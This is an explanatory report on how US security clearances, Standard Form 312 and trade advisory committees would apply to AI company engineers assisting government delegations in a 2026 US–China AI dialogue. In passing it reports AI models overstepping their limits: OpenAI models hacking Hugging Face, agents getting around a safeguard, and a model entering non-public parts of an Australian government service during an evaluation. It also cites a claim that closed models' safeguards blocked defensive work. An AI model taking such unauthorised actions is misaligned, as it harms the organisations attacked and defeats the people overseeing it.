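# Security clearances and confidentiality duties for company staff on government delegations

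## Why company engineers might be needed in closed talks between governments

Governments sometimes bring employees of private companies into confidential talks with other governments, or consult them nearby during the talks, because those employees know things that officials do not. Trade negotiators have done this for decades. The practice needs rules because the employees later return to firms that could profit from what the governments said. In the United States, the rules come mainly from security clearances, signed secrecy agreements and conflict-of-interest law. Advanced AI has given these rules a new use, because only a few companies build the strongest models. When one of those models causes damage across a border, two governments may have to privately discuss a system that neither of them built.

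In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that closed American models had been no help in the defence because their safeguards blocked the work, and that the team had fought the attack with an open model from China. If the target had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have wanted to know whether anyone ordered the attack, whether it had stopped, and whether the same model was running anywhere else. US officials could have said that they had not ordered it, but for most of the other answers they would have depended on people at OpenAI who could read the model's logs.

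A slow or muddled answer could do harm. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which summarises LaRoche's argument, also describes a second incident. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Before passing such an assurance to another government, a government would have to decide whether it believed the company.

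The engineer might not need to be in the room. Someone from the company could brief officials the day before and stay available by phone. This works if the other side asks questions that the briefing covered and the official understands the answers well enough to handle the next question. Whether the official can do so depends on how many experts the government itself employs.

### Delegations and the people on them

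A delegation is the group that a government accredits to represent it at a meeting with other governments. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty because of their office alone. Most other people need a document called "full powers", or some other sign that the states concerned accept them as representatives. If someone without authority tries to conclude a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law.

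Many closed sessions, meaning meetings whose proceedings the parties agree not to disclose, are not meant to produce a treaty. The working rule in these sessions is that the head of the delegation speaks for the government, and the others speak when the head wants them to. An engineer therefore could not bind the United States with a careless sentence, but could still give the other side a wrong idea of the U.S. position or reveal information that a later correction could not take back.

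Usage varies between forums, but the main distinction is between members, advisers and witnesses. A member of the delegation normally sits through the session, sees the delegation's instructions and may present the government's position on a topic. Some advisers sit behind the members and pass them notes, so they hear everything the members hear, while others stay at home and only comment on drafts. A witness comes in for one item, answers factual questions about it and leaves, and does not need to know what the government hopes to get from the meeting.

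The Security Council offers a public example of the witness's role. Its rules let it invite people it considers competent to supply information, and on 23 September 2026 it heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Delangue, none of whom represented a state. Roytburg reported that Amodei asked for a global alert system and Altman for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Even a witness may therefore promote a policy, and whoever presides over a closed session would have to decide how far beyond the facts a company's engineer may go.

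### Three kinds of secret

People who worry about leaks from such talks may be worried about different leaks. At least three kinds of information could get out, and a rule that protects one may do nothing to protect the others.

The most familiar kind of secret in these talks is the home government's negotiating position. Suppose the US delegation plans to ask for notice of serious incidents within a day but would settle for three days. An engineer on the delegation mentions the fallback to a manager at work, the manager repeats it to a business partner in China, and the Chinese side now has no reason to agree to less than three days. Such leaks come from the government's own people and those they talk to. The US government usually protects this information by classifying it, showing it only to people with a clearance (a government finding that a person is eligible to see classified information),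 and having them sign Standard Form 312, the US nondisclosure agreement for classified material. Trade negotiators also hold sensitive material that is not classified, which separate rules cover.

What the other government says in confidence needs protection for a different reason, which is that a leak would harm that government first and then the talks. For example, a Chinese official might admit in a closed session that a laboratory in Shanghai lost control of an AI agent for two days. Anyone on the American side could leak this, including an official who wants to look tough on China or an engineer whose employer competes with the laboratory for customers. Chinese officials would then have little reason to admit anything again. US classification rules cover such material as "foreign government information", but China cannot enforce those rules against an American engineer. It has to rely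 on the US government to punish a breach that might embarrass only China.

Companies' trade secrets are at risk from almost everyone present. To explain the Hugging Face incident properly, an OpenAI engineer might have to describe how the agents got around a safeguard, which would reveal how the safeguard works. The Chinese delegation would hear this, as would any engineer from Google or Anthropic whom the US government had brought along. A clearance does little to protect against the rival's engineer, because it shows only that the government trusts that person with its own secrets. OpenAI would have to rely on trade-secret law and private contracts. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, also forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, but Congress wrote it chiefly for people in government service. Whether it covers the rival's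 engineer depends on the terms on which that engineer attends.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026 makes these distinctions pressing, though its origins are a little earlier. On 24 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian spoke of carrying out a consensus on AI that the two heads of state had already reached, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026), but gave no date for it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met once that year by then, in Beijing in May. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of their May and September meetings, so the agreement to talk most likely dates from Beijing.

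The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, had announced beforehand that Bessent was open to discussing shared risks. 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of that report, explains why a finance minister would lead talks on AI. A senior US official said it made sense for Bessent to take the chair because he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, were the administration's main leads on China. The plan was for a few hours of talks on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters, with working-level meetings that might run into Monday. Bessent expected the AI part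 to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

At that meeting, the US proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that bear on national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the talks left out export controls on chips. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and described it as part of their existing economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). So the dialogue on AI began as one item on a trade agenda, led by officials who mainly handle tariffs and finance. They may have brought technical staff, but neither government has said so.

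After the leaders' summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a standing arrangement. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both versions also provide for a communication channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. That difference may be only a matter of taste, but the governments also haven't published a definition of a reportable incident, and people with technical knowledge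 would have to help write one.

Bessent has described the purpose of the dialogue twice, and the descriptions point to different kinds of work. In September, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted an emergency line for incidents and a common understanding of the main dangers, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

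The case for including company engineers is stronger for alerts than for testing methods. An alert is urgent and concerns one company's model, and often nobody outside that company will have the facts. Testing methods are a less urgent and more general subject, and the US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, who could present a good deal without any company's help. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. If the governments did this, the early sessions would put few trade secrets at risk, but they would also be of limited use in an emergency.

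An engineer's presence can also be awkward when the talks concern an incident involving their own company. Bessent, the head of the US delegation, told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a swarm of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face affair. An OpenAI engineer at a session on the affair would have known more about it than anyone else present, but would also have worked for the company Bessent blamed.

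It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI, but does not mention a session of the dialogue. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had talked about superintelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", which they did not define. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. By early December, no report had emerged that the two sides had held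 a separate session or called one off.

The public record on attendance is also thin. It names Bessent and He as the leads in September. Greer joined them on a video call on 6 November, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes the call as about economic and trade issues and does not mention AI. There is no known list of the other delegates, and no known report that company staff took part on either side. The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel. China's foreign ministry refers to an "inter-governmental dialogue" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but that phrase does not rule out company staff, because a government can include private individuals in its delegation.

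### Three views on company staff

One view is that governments should use company employees as cleared advisers, who keep their jobs and comment on confidential negotiating material, as the Office of the US Trade Representative does with its industry committees. Another is that engineers should join the government temporarily and owe it an employee's duties. US federal agencies can arrange this by appointing someone as a special government employee for at most 130 days in a year. The White House appointed the technology investor David Sacks on those terms in 2025 to lead its work on AI and cryptocurrency. A third view is that company staff should stay out of the room and officials should question them before and after the talks. The Obama administration went part of the way towards this in 2010, when it stopped appointing registered lobbyists to federal advisory committees.

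## How security clearances work for private companies and their staff

An engineer who will see the US negotiating position, whether as an outside adviser or a temporary official, normally needs a security clearance. If the engineer stays on a company's payroll, the company may need one too. The main rules for both are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117).

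A personnel clearance covers one person, while a facility clearance is a finding that a company is eligible for classified information up to a set level. The levels depend on the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to the organisation rather than its premises, and the company needs separate approval to keep classified papers in its offices.

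### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and the sponsored company must need classified information for a legitimate purpose of the US government or a foreign one. For example, OpenAI would probably meet this requirement if the Treasury hired it to help investigate AI incidents abroad and the work involved intelligence reports. Wanting to be ready in case the Treasury asks for help would probably not be enough.

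The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the checking. A company seeking clearance must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Three of its officials need personnel clearances: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, the security officer in charge of protective measures, and the official who looks for insiders who might misuse their access. One employee can hold more than one of these posts.

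Other powerful people, such as a majority shareholder or a director with influence over the classified work, must either get clearances or accept formal exclusion, which the board records in a resolution. A founder who did not want a clearance could therefore stay at an AI company, as long as they could not interfere with its classified contracts. That would be hard to arrange if the founder were also the chief executive. Some companies put their classified work in a subsidiary, which the government assesses separately from the parent.

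An AI company is likely to spend more time accounting for foreign money. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, have invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. A company seeking a clearance declares such interests on Standard Form 328. The form covers foreign shareholdings of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts, and revenue from foreign customers if it makes up 30 percent or more of the total. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions worldwide could reach the revenue threshold with no foreign shareholders.

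Declaring a foreign interest does not disqualify the company. Officials must judge whether a foreign person or government has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm the classified work. They consider factors such as how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government is involved, and any record of espionage against the United States.

The remedy depends on how much power the investor has. If a Gulf fund owns 6 percent of an AI company and has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. The directors identify the shareholder, certify that it will not get classified information, and confirm every year that the arrangement still works. If the fund is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the government may ask for a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board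 as an outside director.

An investor that effectively controls the company has to give up more. Under a special security agreement, the investor keeps minority representation on the board, but the company normally gets Top Secret and other especially sensitive material only after the government finds that access is consistent with national security. Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the investor transfers its voting rights to cleared, government-approved US citizens, and the company faces no extra limits on the classified material it can access.

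None of the leading US AI developers is known to be under foreign control, so the lighter measures would probably be enough for foreign shareholdings. Foreign revenue and debt require other remedies, such as changing the terms of a loan or separating the unit that does classified work from the rest of the company. The company must also update its declaration when its answers change materially, and tell the government about any negotiations that could reasonably lead to foreign control. AI companies raise money so often that they could have to make these reports regularly.

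Fully clearing a company is a lot of work for a few days of talks, so an agency can instead ask for a limited clearance that covers one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. It can also leave the company out of the process and deal with an individual directly. The Code of Federal Regulations does not restrict an agency's power to give classified information to an individual of its choice, and an agency that hires a consultant directly clears that person under its own procedures. The Commerce Department runs a separate clearance process for trade advisers.

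Clearing only the engineer would be simpler but would leave gaps. The company could not store the papers, and the engineer could not discuss them with uncleared colleagues, even to check a technical point. Officials would also have no automatic reason to examine who owned the company. A foreign investor with a board seat could then pressure the engineer, and the company would have made no security commitments to the government.

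### Clearing the engineer

When a cleared company decides that an engineer needs to see classified information to work on a classified contract, it asks the government to assess the engineer. The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, which covers homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives abroad, close foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. An AI researcher with former classmates and co-authors in several countries may spend the longest on the foreign contacts. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete and is not allowed to use it for anything else, such as deciding whom to promote.

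The government has begun to replace this form with a simpler one, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, but the rollout is at an early stage. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, records just over 300 completed questionnaires between April and June 2026.

Investigators then check what the engineer has written. A Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, which is mostly record checks. A Top Secret clearance requires a Tier 5 investigation, in which investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The government is merging its five tiers into three. Under the new system, Secret clearances fall under "moderate risk" and Top Secret clearances under "high risk", according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress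 Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

In the next stage, adjudication, officials decide whether to trust the applicant. They use thirteen guidelines from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a 2017 policy of the Director of National Intelligence, which cover matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. They consider the person's life as a whole and must refuse a clearance if they are still in doubt. An applicant can contest a refusal, but the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question the government's judgment in these decisions.

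Foreign influence is likely to be the hardest guideline for many AI engineers. Adjudicators ask whether a relative, friend, business partner or investment abroad could be used to pressure or tempt the applicant. Parents in Beijing would be a greater concern than parents in Ottawa, though neither would decide the case by itself. Deep ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour, as does evidence that contact with the foreign person is rare and casual.

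The guideline on outside activities covers paid or unpaid work for foreign governments, companies and individuals. It also covers work for any organisation, including American ones, that analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. An engineer who advises a think tank on AI policy in the evenings should therefore declare that work. Adjudicators consider whether the side job might lead to a leak of classified information, not whether the engineer's main job might influence the advice that the government gets.

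Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance, which matters because many researchers at the leading AI companies are foreign nationals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can grant a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" in rare cases. The person must have unusual expertise that is urgently needed for a specific government contract, and there must be no readily available citizen who has or could get a clearance.

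This authorization goes no higher than Secret. It excludes intelligence information, anything that the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country, and information that a third government has given the United States in confidence. A British engineer at OpenAI could use it to read a Secret American report on a hacked server if officials had approved the report for release to Britain. The engineer could not use it to learn what Chinese officials had said in confidence about the same server, so it would be almost useless in a closed session with China.

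Foreign staff can also lose access to their company's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed controls on two Anthropic models. Just Security reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. If one of the models had caused an incident while the controls were in place, some of the people best able to explain it might have been unable to run the model.

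Vetting continues after the government grants a clearance. DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records generate alerts that officials follow up. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that also covers clearance news. Company representatives have complained that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract or programme, and that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. An alert about an old debt might therefore make an engineer with a valid clearance unavailable for a delegation's session.

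Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, cleared people must also report their private foreign travel, normally in advance, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. Meeting Chinese engineers as part of a US delegation would be official business. But if one of the engineers sent a cleared delegate a friendly message the following month and the two stayed in touch, the delegate would probably have to report the relationship. Employers must also report adverse information about their cleared staff and any attempt to coax secrets out of them.

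### How long it takes and what it costs

ClearanceJobs published the average times for contractors' employees that DCSA gave an industry advisory committee in 2026. The prices, which government agencies pay, come from DCSA (2025) and apply from October 2026.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
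| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Price to the Pentagon, including adjudication | $735 | $6,240 |
| Price to other agencies, without adjudication | $455 | $5,890 |

DCSA charges extra in some cases, such as $990 when an investigation needs coverage abroad and $1,056 when something in a Secret case triggers a full interview with the applicant. Continuous vetting costs less than $100 per person a year. These sums are small compared with an AI engineer's salary, so time is a much bigger obstacle than money.

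The times in the table are uncertain. The Performance Accountability Council gives shorter average investigation times across the whole government, 57 days at moderate risk and 82 at high risk. For investigations in the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, the council's main report gives 67 days, while its supplement for the same quarter gives 60. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the congressional audit office GAO, found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data. Still, a contractor's engineer should probably expect to wait at least half a year.

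The average timetable for a Top Secret clearance is too slow for the US–China AI dialogue. The two governments announced the dialogue in late September 2026 and planned their next exchange for November. An engineer who applied at the time of the announcement would, on the average timetable, get the clearance in late May 2027. The company might also need a clearance. DCSA aims to finish vetting companies within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90 percent of cases, but any agreement about foreign ownership would take extra time.

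Company staff can sometimes get access faster. DCSA can grant a US citizen temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, before the investigation is complete, if it has found nothing adverse. Agencies are also supposed to accept each other's clearances, so an engineer who already has one for a Pentagon contract need not start again. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526, the main order on classified information, allows the head of an agency to disclose such information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception might cover a runaway AI agent in a hospital network, but it would not cover a scheduled meeting about testing standards.

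The surest method would be to clear a few engineers at each company before a serious incident occurs. But companies must keep their clearance requests to the minimum their contracts require and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. The government could solve this by giving each company a contract to help with such incidents. The cleared engineers would then have a current task, and officials would know whom to call.

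### The promise in Standard Form 312

The engineer must sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement, before seeing anything classified. It is a contract between the engineer and the United States, and the employer is not a party to it. An engineer who refuses to sign gets no access, and the company must report the refusal.

Under the opening clause, the promise covers unmarked information and speech, so an engineer who hears the US fallback position in a hotel corridor is as bound as one who reads it in a folder. The promise also covers information that the government is still deciding whether to classify, but not information that it has chosen not to classify, even if everyone at the meeting understood that the discussion was private.

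The signer confirms in the second clause that they have had a security briefing. The main promise, in the third clause, is never to reveal classified information unless the signer has verified that the recipient is authorised to receive it or has written permission from the responsible agency. There is no exception for a manager, a company lawyer or a chief executive. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before repeating it.

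Under the fourth clause, a signer who breaches the agreement may lose the clearance and the job that depends on it, and may face prosecution under several criminal statutes. The fifth gives the government any royalties or other payments the signer earns from an unauthorised disclosure. The sixth allows the government to ask a court for an order to prevent such a disclosure. The seventh states that classified material belongs to the government and that the signer must return it on demand or when the work ends.

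The eighth clause binds the signer to the duty during the period of access and at all times afterwards, unless the government grants a written release. An engineer who attended one session in 2026 and joined another company in 2030 would still be bound. The remaining clauses are mostly routine legal terms, though one preserves the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general under the whistleblower laws.

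The criminal penalties for leaks can be severe, but no general statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Section 793 of the federal criminal code carries up to ten years in prison for mishandling information "relating to the national defense", and Section 794 allows life imprisonment or death for some cases of passing such information to a foreign government. Section 1924 carries up to five years for officials, contractors and consultants who knowingly remove classified documents without authority and intend to keep them in an unauthorised place. Courts have read "national defense" broadly, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that it covered, for example, how many hours' notice the US government would accept after an AI incident.

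The contract can cover conduct that the criminal law does not, as *Snepp v. United States* (1980) showed. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA's work in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument, and gave the government all the profits from the book.

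The majority reasoned that Snepp had broken a relationship of trust, and that foreign sources would be less willing to help the CIA if they doubted it could keep secrets. The three dissenters replied that no law authorised the Court to take the profits of a book that revealed no secrets. The majority's point about foreign confidence also applies well to diplomacy, since Chinese officials would want to see how the US government treated an American who disclosed confidential information.

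Other parts of the case apply less well to an AI engineer. Snepp had promised to submit everything for review, but Standard Form 312 contains no such general promise. People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a different form, which does require review before publication. An engineer who had signed only Standard Form 312 could write an article about the talks without showing it to anyone, but would risk misjudging what was classified.

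The remedy is also easier to apply to a book than to a business. Snepp's royalties were easy to find and plainly came from the breach. If an engineer told a manager that the two governments were about to agree on a testing standard, and the company redesigned a product in time, most of the gain would go to the company. The engineer might get nothing beyond the usual salary, which would leave the government little to claim under the fifth clause. Officials could threaten to revoke the company's facility clearance if it had one, but they would not have that option if they had cleared only the engineer.

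### What a clearance does not settle

A clearance gives its holder no right to see any particular document. The person who controls the information must also decide that the recipient needs it for an official task, a requirement known as need-to-know. This lets a delegation share information selectively. The Treasury could, for example, show a cleared OpenAI engineer the intelligence on a hacked server but withhold the instructions on what to offer China.

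A clearance also does not test for ordinary commercial conflicts. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in OpenAI and the talks concern a rule that would cost OpenAI a great deal. An adjudicator who followed the guidelines would probably find those shares reassuring, since the engineer has no debts and the company is American. The Code of Federal Regulations allows for financial disclosure forms when an agency requires them, but a person can pass every stage of the clearance process with a large stake in the outcome of the talks. Separate rules on conflicts of interest have to deal with such stakes.

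A clearance also does little to protect one company's trade secrets from a rival's engineer unless the government classifies them. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and only if a leak would damage national security. An OpenAI engineer's account of how a safeguard failed might meet that test once the government has it, especially if others could exploit the same weakness. If officials did not classify the account, the rival's engineer could repeat it without violating Standard Form 312.

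### Where the AI companies stand

OpenAI has made the most explicit public commitment to supply cleared staff. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, the company said that cleared engineers would work alongside the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The agreement concerns the use of OpenAI's models on classified systems. The company did not say how many staff would be involved.

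These people have a different job from an adviser on a delegation. OpenAI presented them partly as a check on the Pentagon, which might otherwise use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. They are there to uphold OpenAI's policies, and the Pentagon accepted them on those terms. The head of a delegation to China would want an engineer whose first duty was to the government. The same person might be able to do both jobs, but no one could tell from the clearance which duty came first.

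OpenAI has an Industrial Security team in San Francisco and Washington that gets employees the clearances, briefings and government approvals they need for classified programmes, according to its job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist*. OpenAI also expected to join a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the Pentagon, which could give officials a way to identify suitable people.

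On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had approved eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Network approval is different from a facility clearance, but staff who support systems that hold classified information generally need personal clearances. Anthropic was not on the list, but it had an earlier agreement for classified use of its models, so it may well have cleared staff too.

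Clearances may soon matter for research as well as for government contracts. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency may require clearances for AI work on cryptography and may want to see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. If the agency goes ahead, the companies will probably have more cleared researchers, some of whom will know classified facts about their own companies' models. Those researchers would be better informed advisers to a US delegation, but it would also be riskier to let them answer questions from the Chinese side.

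For now, the government could most quickly bring in engineers who already have clearances from defence work. The Pentagon takes about two days on average to accept a person whom another part of the department has already vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though a transfer to the Treasury might take longer. The choice of engineer would then depend partly on which companies had Pentagon contracts. If the next incident involved a model from a company without one, the people who understood it best might still be applying for clearance.

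## The case for cleared industry advisers: the US trade committees

An engineer whose company has no defence contract could get into confidential negotiations as a cleared adviser. For about fifty years, the US government has asked company employees on its trade committees to comment in private on its trade proposals while they stay on their employers' payrolls. The Commerce Department vets industry advisers through its own process, so they have not needed a Pentagon contract. People who want AI engineers to serve as cleared advisers can point to these committees as a working model.

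The argument for the committees is that negotiators make mistakes that people in the affected business would notice, and that these are easiest to correct before the other government has seen the text. GAO's *International Trade* (2002), an audit of the committees, quotes a 1974 Senate report predicting that consultation would "strengthen the hand of U.S. negotiators" by teaching them what domestic producers faced abroad. A House report said that producers were "in the best position to assess the effects" of removing trade barriers on their own products. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) was still making the case in its 2015 *Guidelines for Consultation and Engagement*, which say that hearing differing viewpoints during a negotiation "strengthens the U.S. negotiating position".

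GAO collected examples of what happened when officials consulted the committees and when they didn't. In talks on a free trade agreement, a USTR negotiator who had not been meeting one of the committees proposed to phase out the tariff on its product as slowly as possible. This would have protected domestic producers, but many of them had become importers, and the committee wanted the tariff to fall faster. In the talks with Chile, eight to ten advisers, mostly lawyers, read the draft agreement line by line in a Commerce Department reading room. They suggested many changes to USTR, which US officials presented to the Chileans.

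A similar mistake could happen in talks about AI. US officials might propose that each government report every case in which an AI agent uses a password without permission, assuming that this is rare. An engineer might know that agents do it in small ways every day, and that the proposal would generate more reports than either government could handle. If the engineer saw the draft in time, the US side could fix it privately. Otherwise, it might have to withdraw the proposal in front of the Chinese delegation.

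Most of the evidence that the committees improve agreements is testimony. GAO interviewed 27 USTR negotiators, and 18 said they had obtained useful advice from the system, but GAO did not compare agreements made with and without the committees' help. Seven of the 27 preferred to get their advice elsewhere. One found the industry committees too broad for the detailed questions that came up with a single trading partner. Another thought they suited large negotiations, such as the round that created the World Trade Organization, better than the specific disputes that dominate relations between two countries. Talks between the US and China about AI incidents would probably look more like those disputes.

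### Section 135 and the tiers of committees

Congress created the system in section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974, after businesses complained that officials had consulted them too little and too haphazardly in earlier negotiations. Under the section, now part of Title 19 of the U.S. Code, the president must seek private-sector advice on negotiating objectives and bargaining positions before entering a trade agreement and, as far as feasible, before the talks begin. The president delegated this duty to USTR in 1975.

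The committees form three tiers, none of which has authority over another. At the top, the Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations gives overall advice. The president appoints up to 45 members from groups including companies, unions, farmers and consumers. In the middle tier, policy committees cover broad areas such as labour, agriculture and the environment. Most advisers sit in the third tier, on technical committees for particular industries, farm products or subjects such as customs. USTR and the Commerce Department jointly run the industry committees, called Industry Trade Advisory Committees. An AI engineer would fit most naturally on one of these.

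Federal advisory committees normally have to meet in public. Section 135 lets USTR close a trade committee's meeting when an open discussion would seriously compromise US objectives or bargaining positions. Officials closed all the meetings in advance, two years at a time, until a federal court ruled against the practice in 1996. USTR now decides case by case, but it still closed about 80 percent of meetings in fiscal years 1999 to 2001.

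USTR must keep the committees informed about significant developments and the positions of the United States and the other parties. It need not follow their advice, but it must tell them when it departs from it significantly. Advisers may travel with a delegation if its head agrees, but they may not speak or negotiate for the United States.

The committees also gain influence from their reports on major trade agreements. Each affected committee must report to the president, Congress and USTR within 30 days after the president announces an intention to sign. An industry committee's report includes an opinion on whether the agreement provides "equity and reciprocity" for its sector. A negotiator who ignored the committee might face a hostile report just as Congress was deciding whether to approve the deal. The reporting requirement lapsed between 1994 and 2002, and a former USTR official told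 GAO that it had been essential to the process. An understanding with China on AI alerts might never go to Congress for approval, so engineers who advised on it would lack this leverage.

### Joining a committee and reading the papers

The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Industry Trade Advisory Committees Operations Manual* (2018) sets out the detailed rules for the industry committees. Members must be US citizens, must not work full-time for a government and must not be registered as foreign agents. Each represents a US company or organisation, usually their employer. A company does not qualify if foreigners control more than half of its shares. If foreigners own 10 percent or more, the nominee must show that the foreign stake does not amount to control and will not affect the advice. An OpenAI nominee might have to show this, depending on the combined stake of foreign investors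 such as SoftBank and MGX.

Under the manual, every member needs a Secret clearance from the Commerce Department. A clearance from another agency does not count, so an OpenAI engineer already cleared by the Pentagon would still have to go through Commerce's process. Commerce can let a new member attend on temporary eligibility in the meantime. Before the first meeting, the member signs an interim security declaration, attends a security briefing and signs Standard Form 312. The duty of secrecy continues after the member leaves the committee and the clearance expires.

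Members may see classified papers only on US government premises. Officials cannot mail the papers to members, and members cannot take them out of the room. A member's notes of a classified discussion also count as a copy, and the official who supervises the committee reminds members not to take notes. Since nothing classified reaches the company's offices, the company should not need a facility clearance or the ownership checks that come with one.

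Membership is personal, and a member who cannot attend may not send a substitute. Suppose Google's member of a committee works on cloud computing and the committee is about to discuss an incident involving one of Google's AI agents. Google could not send the engineer who built the agent in the member's place. With official approval, the committee's chair could invite the engineer to present, even if the engineer had no clearance, as long as the engineer left afterwards. The committee would get the facts without the engineer hearing what the US government planned to do with them.

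### Two grades of information

The government gives members two grades of confidential information, classified and trade-sensitive. The trade-sensitive grade covers information that officials have determined could reasonably be expected to harm US trade aims if it became public. A fallback offer or an estimate of how much pressure the other government is under could fall into either grade, depending on how officials mark it.

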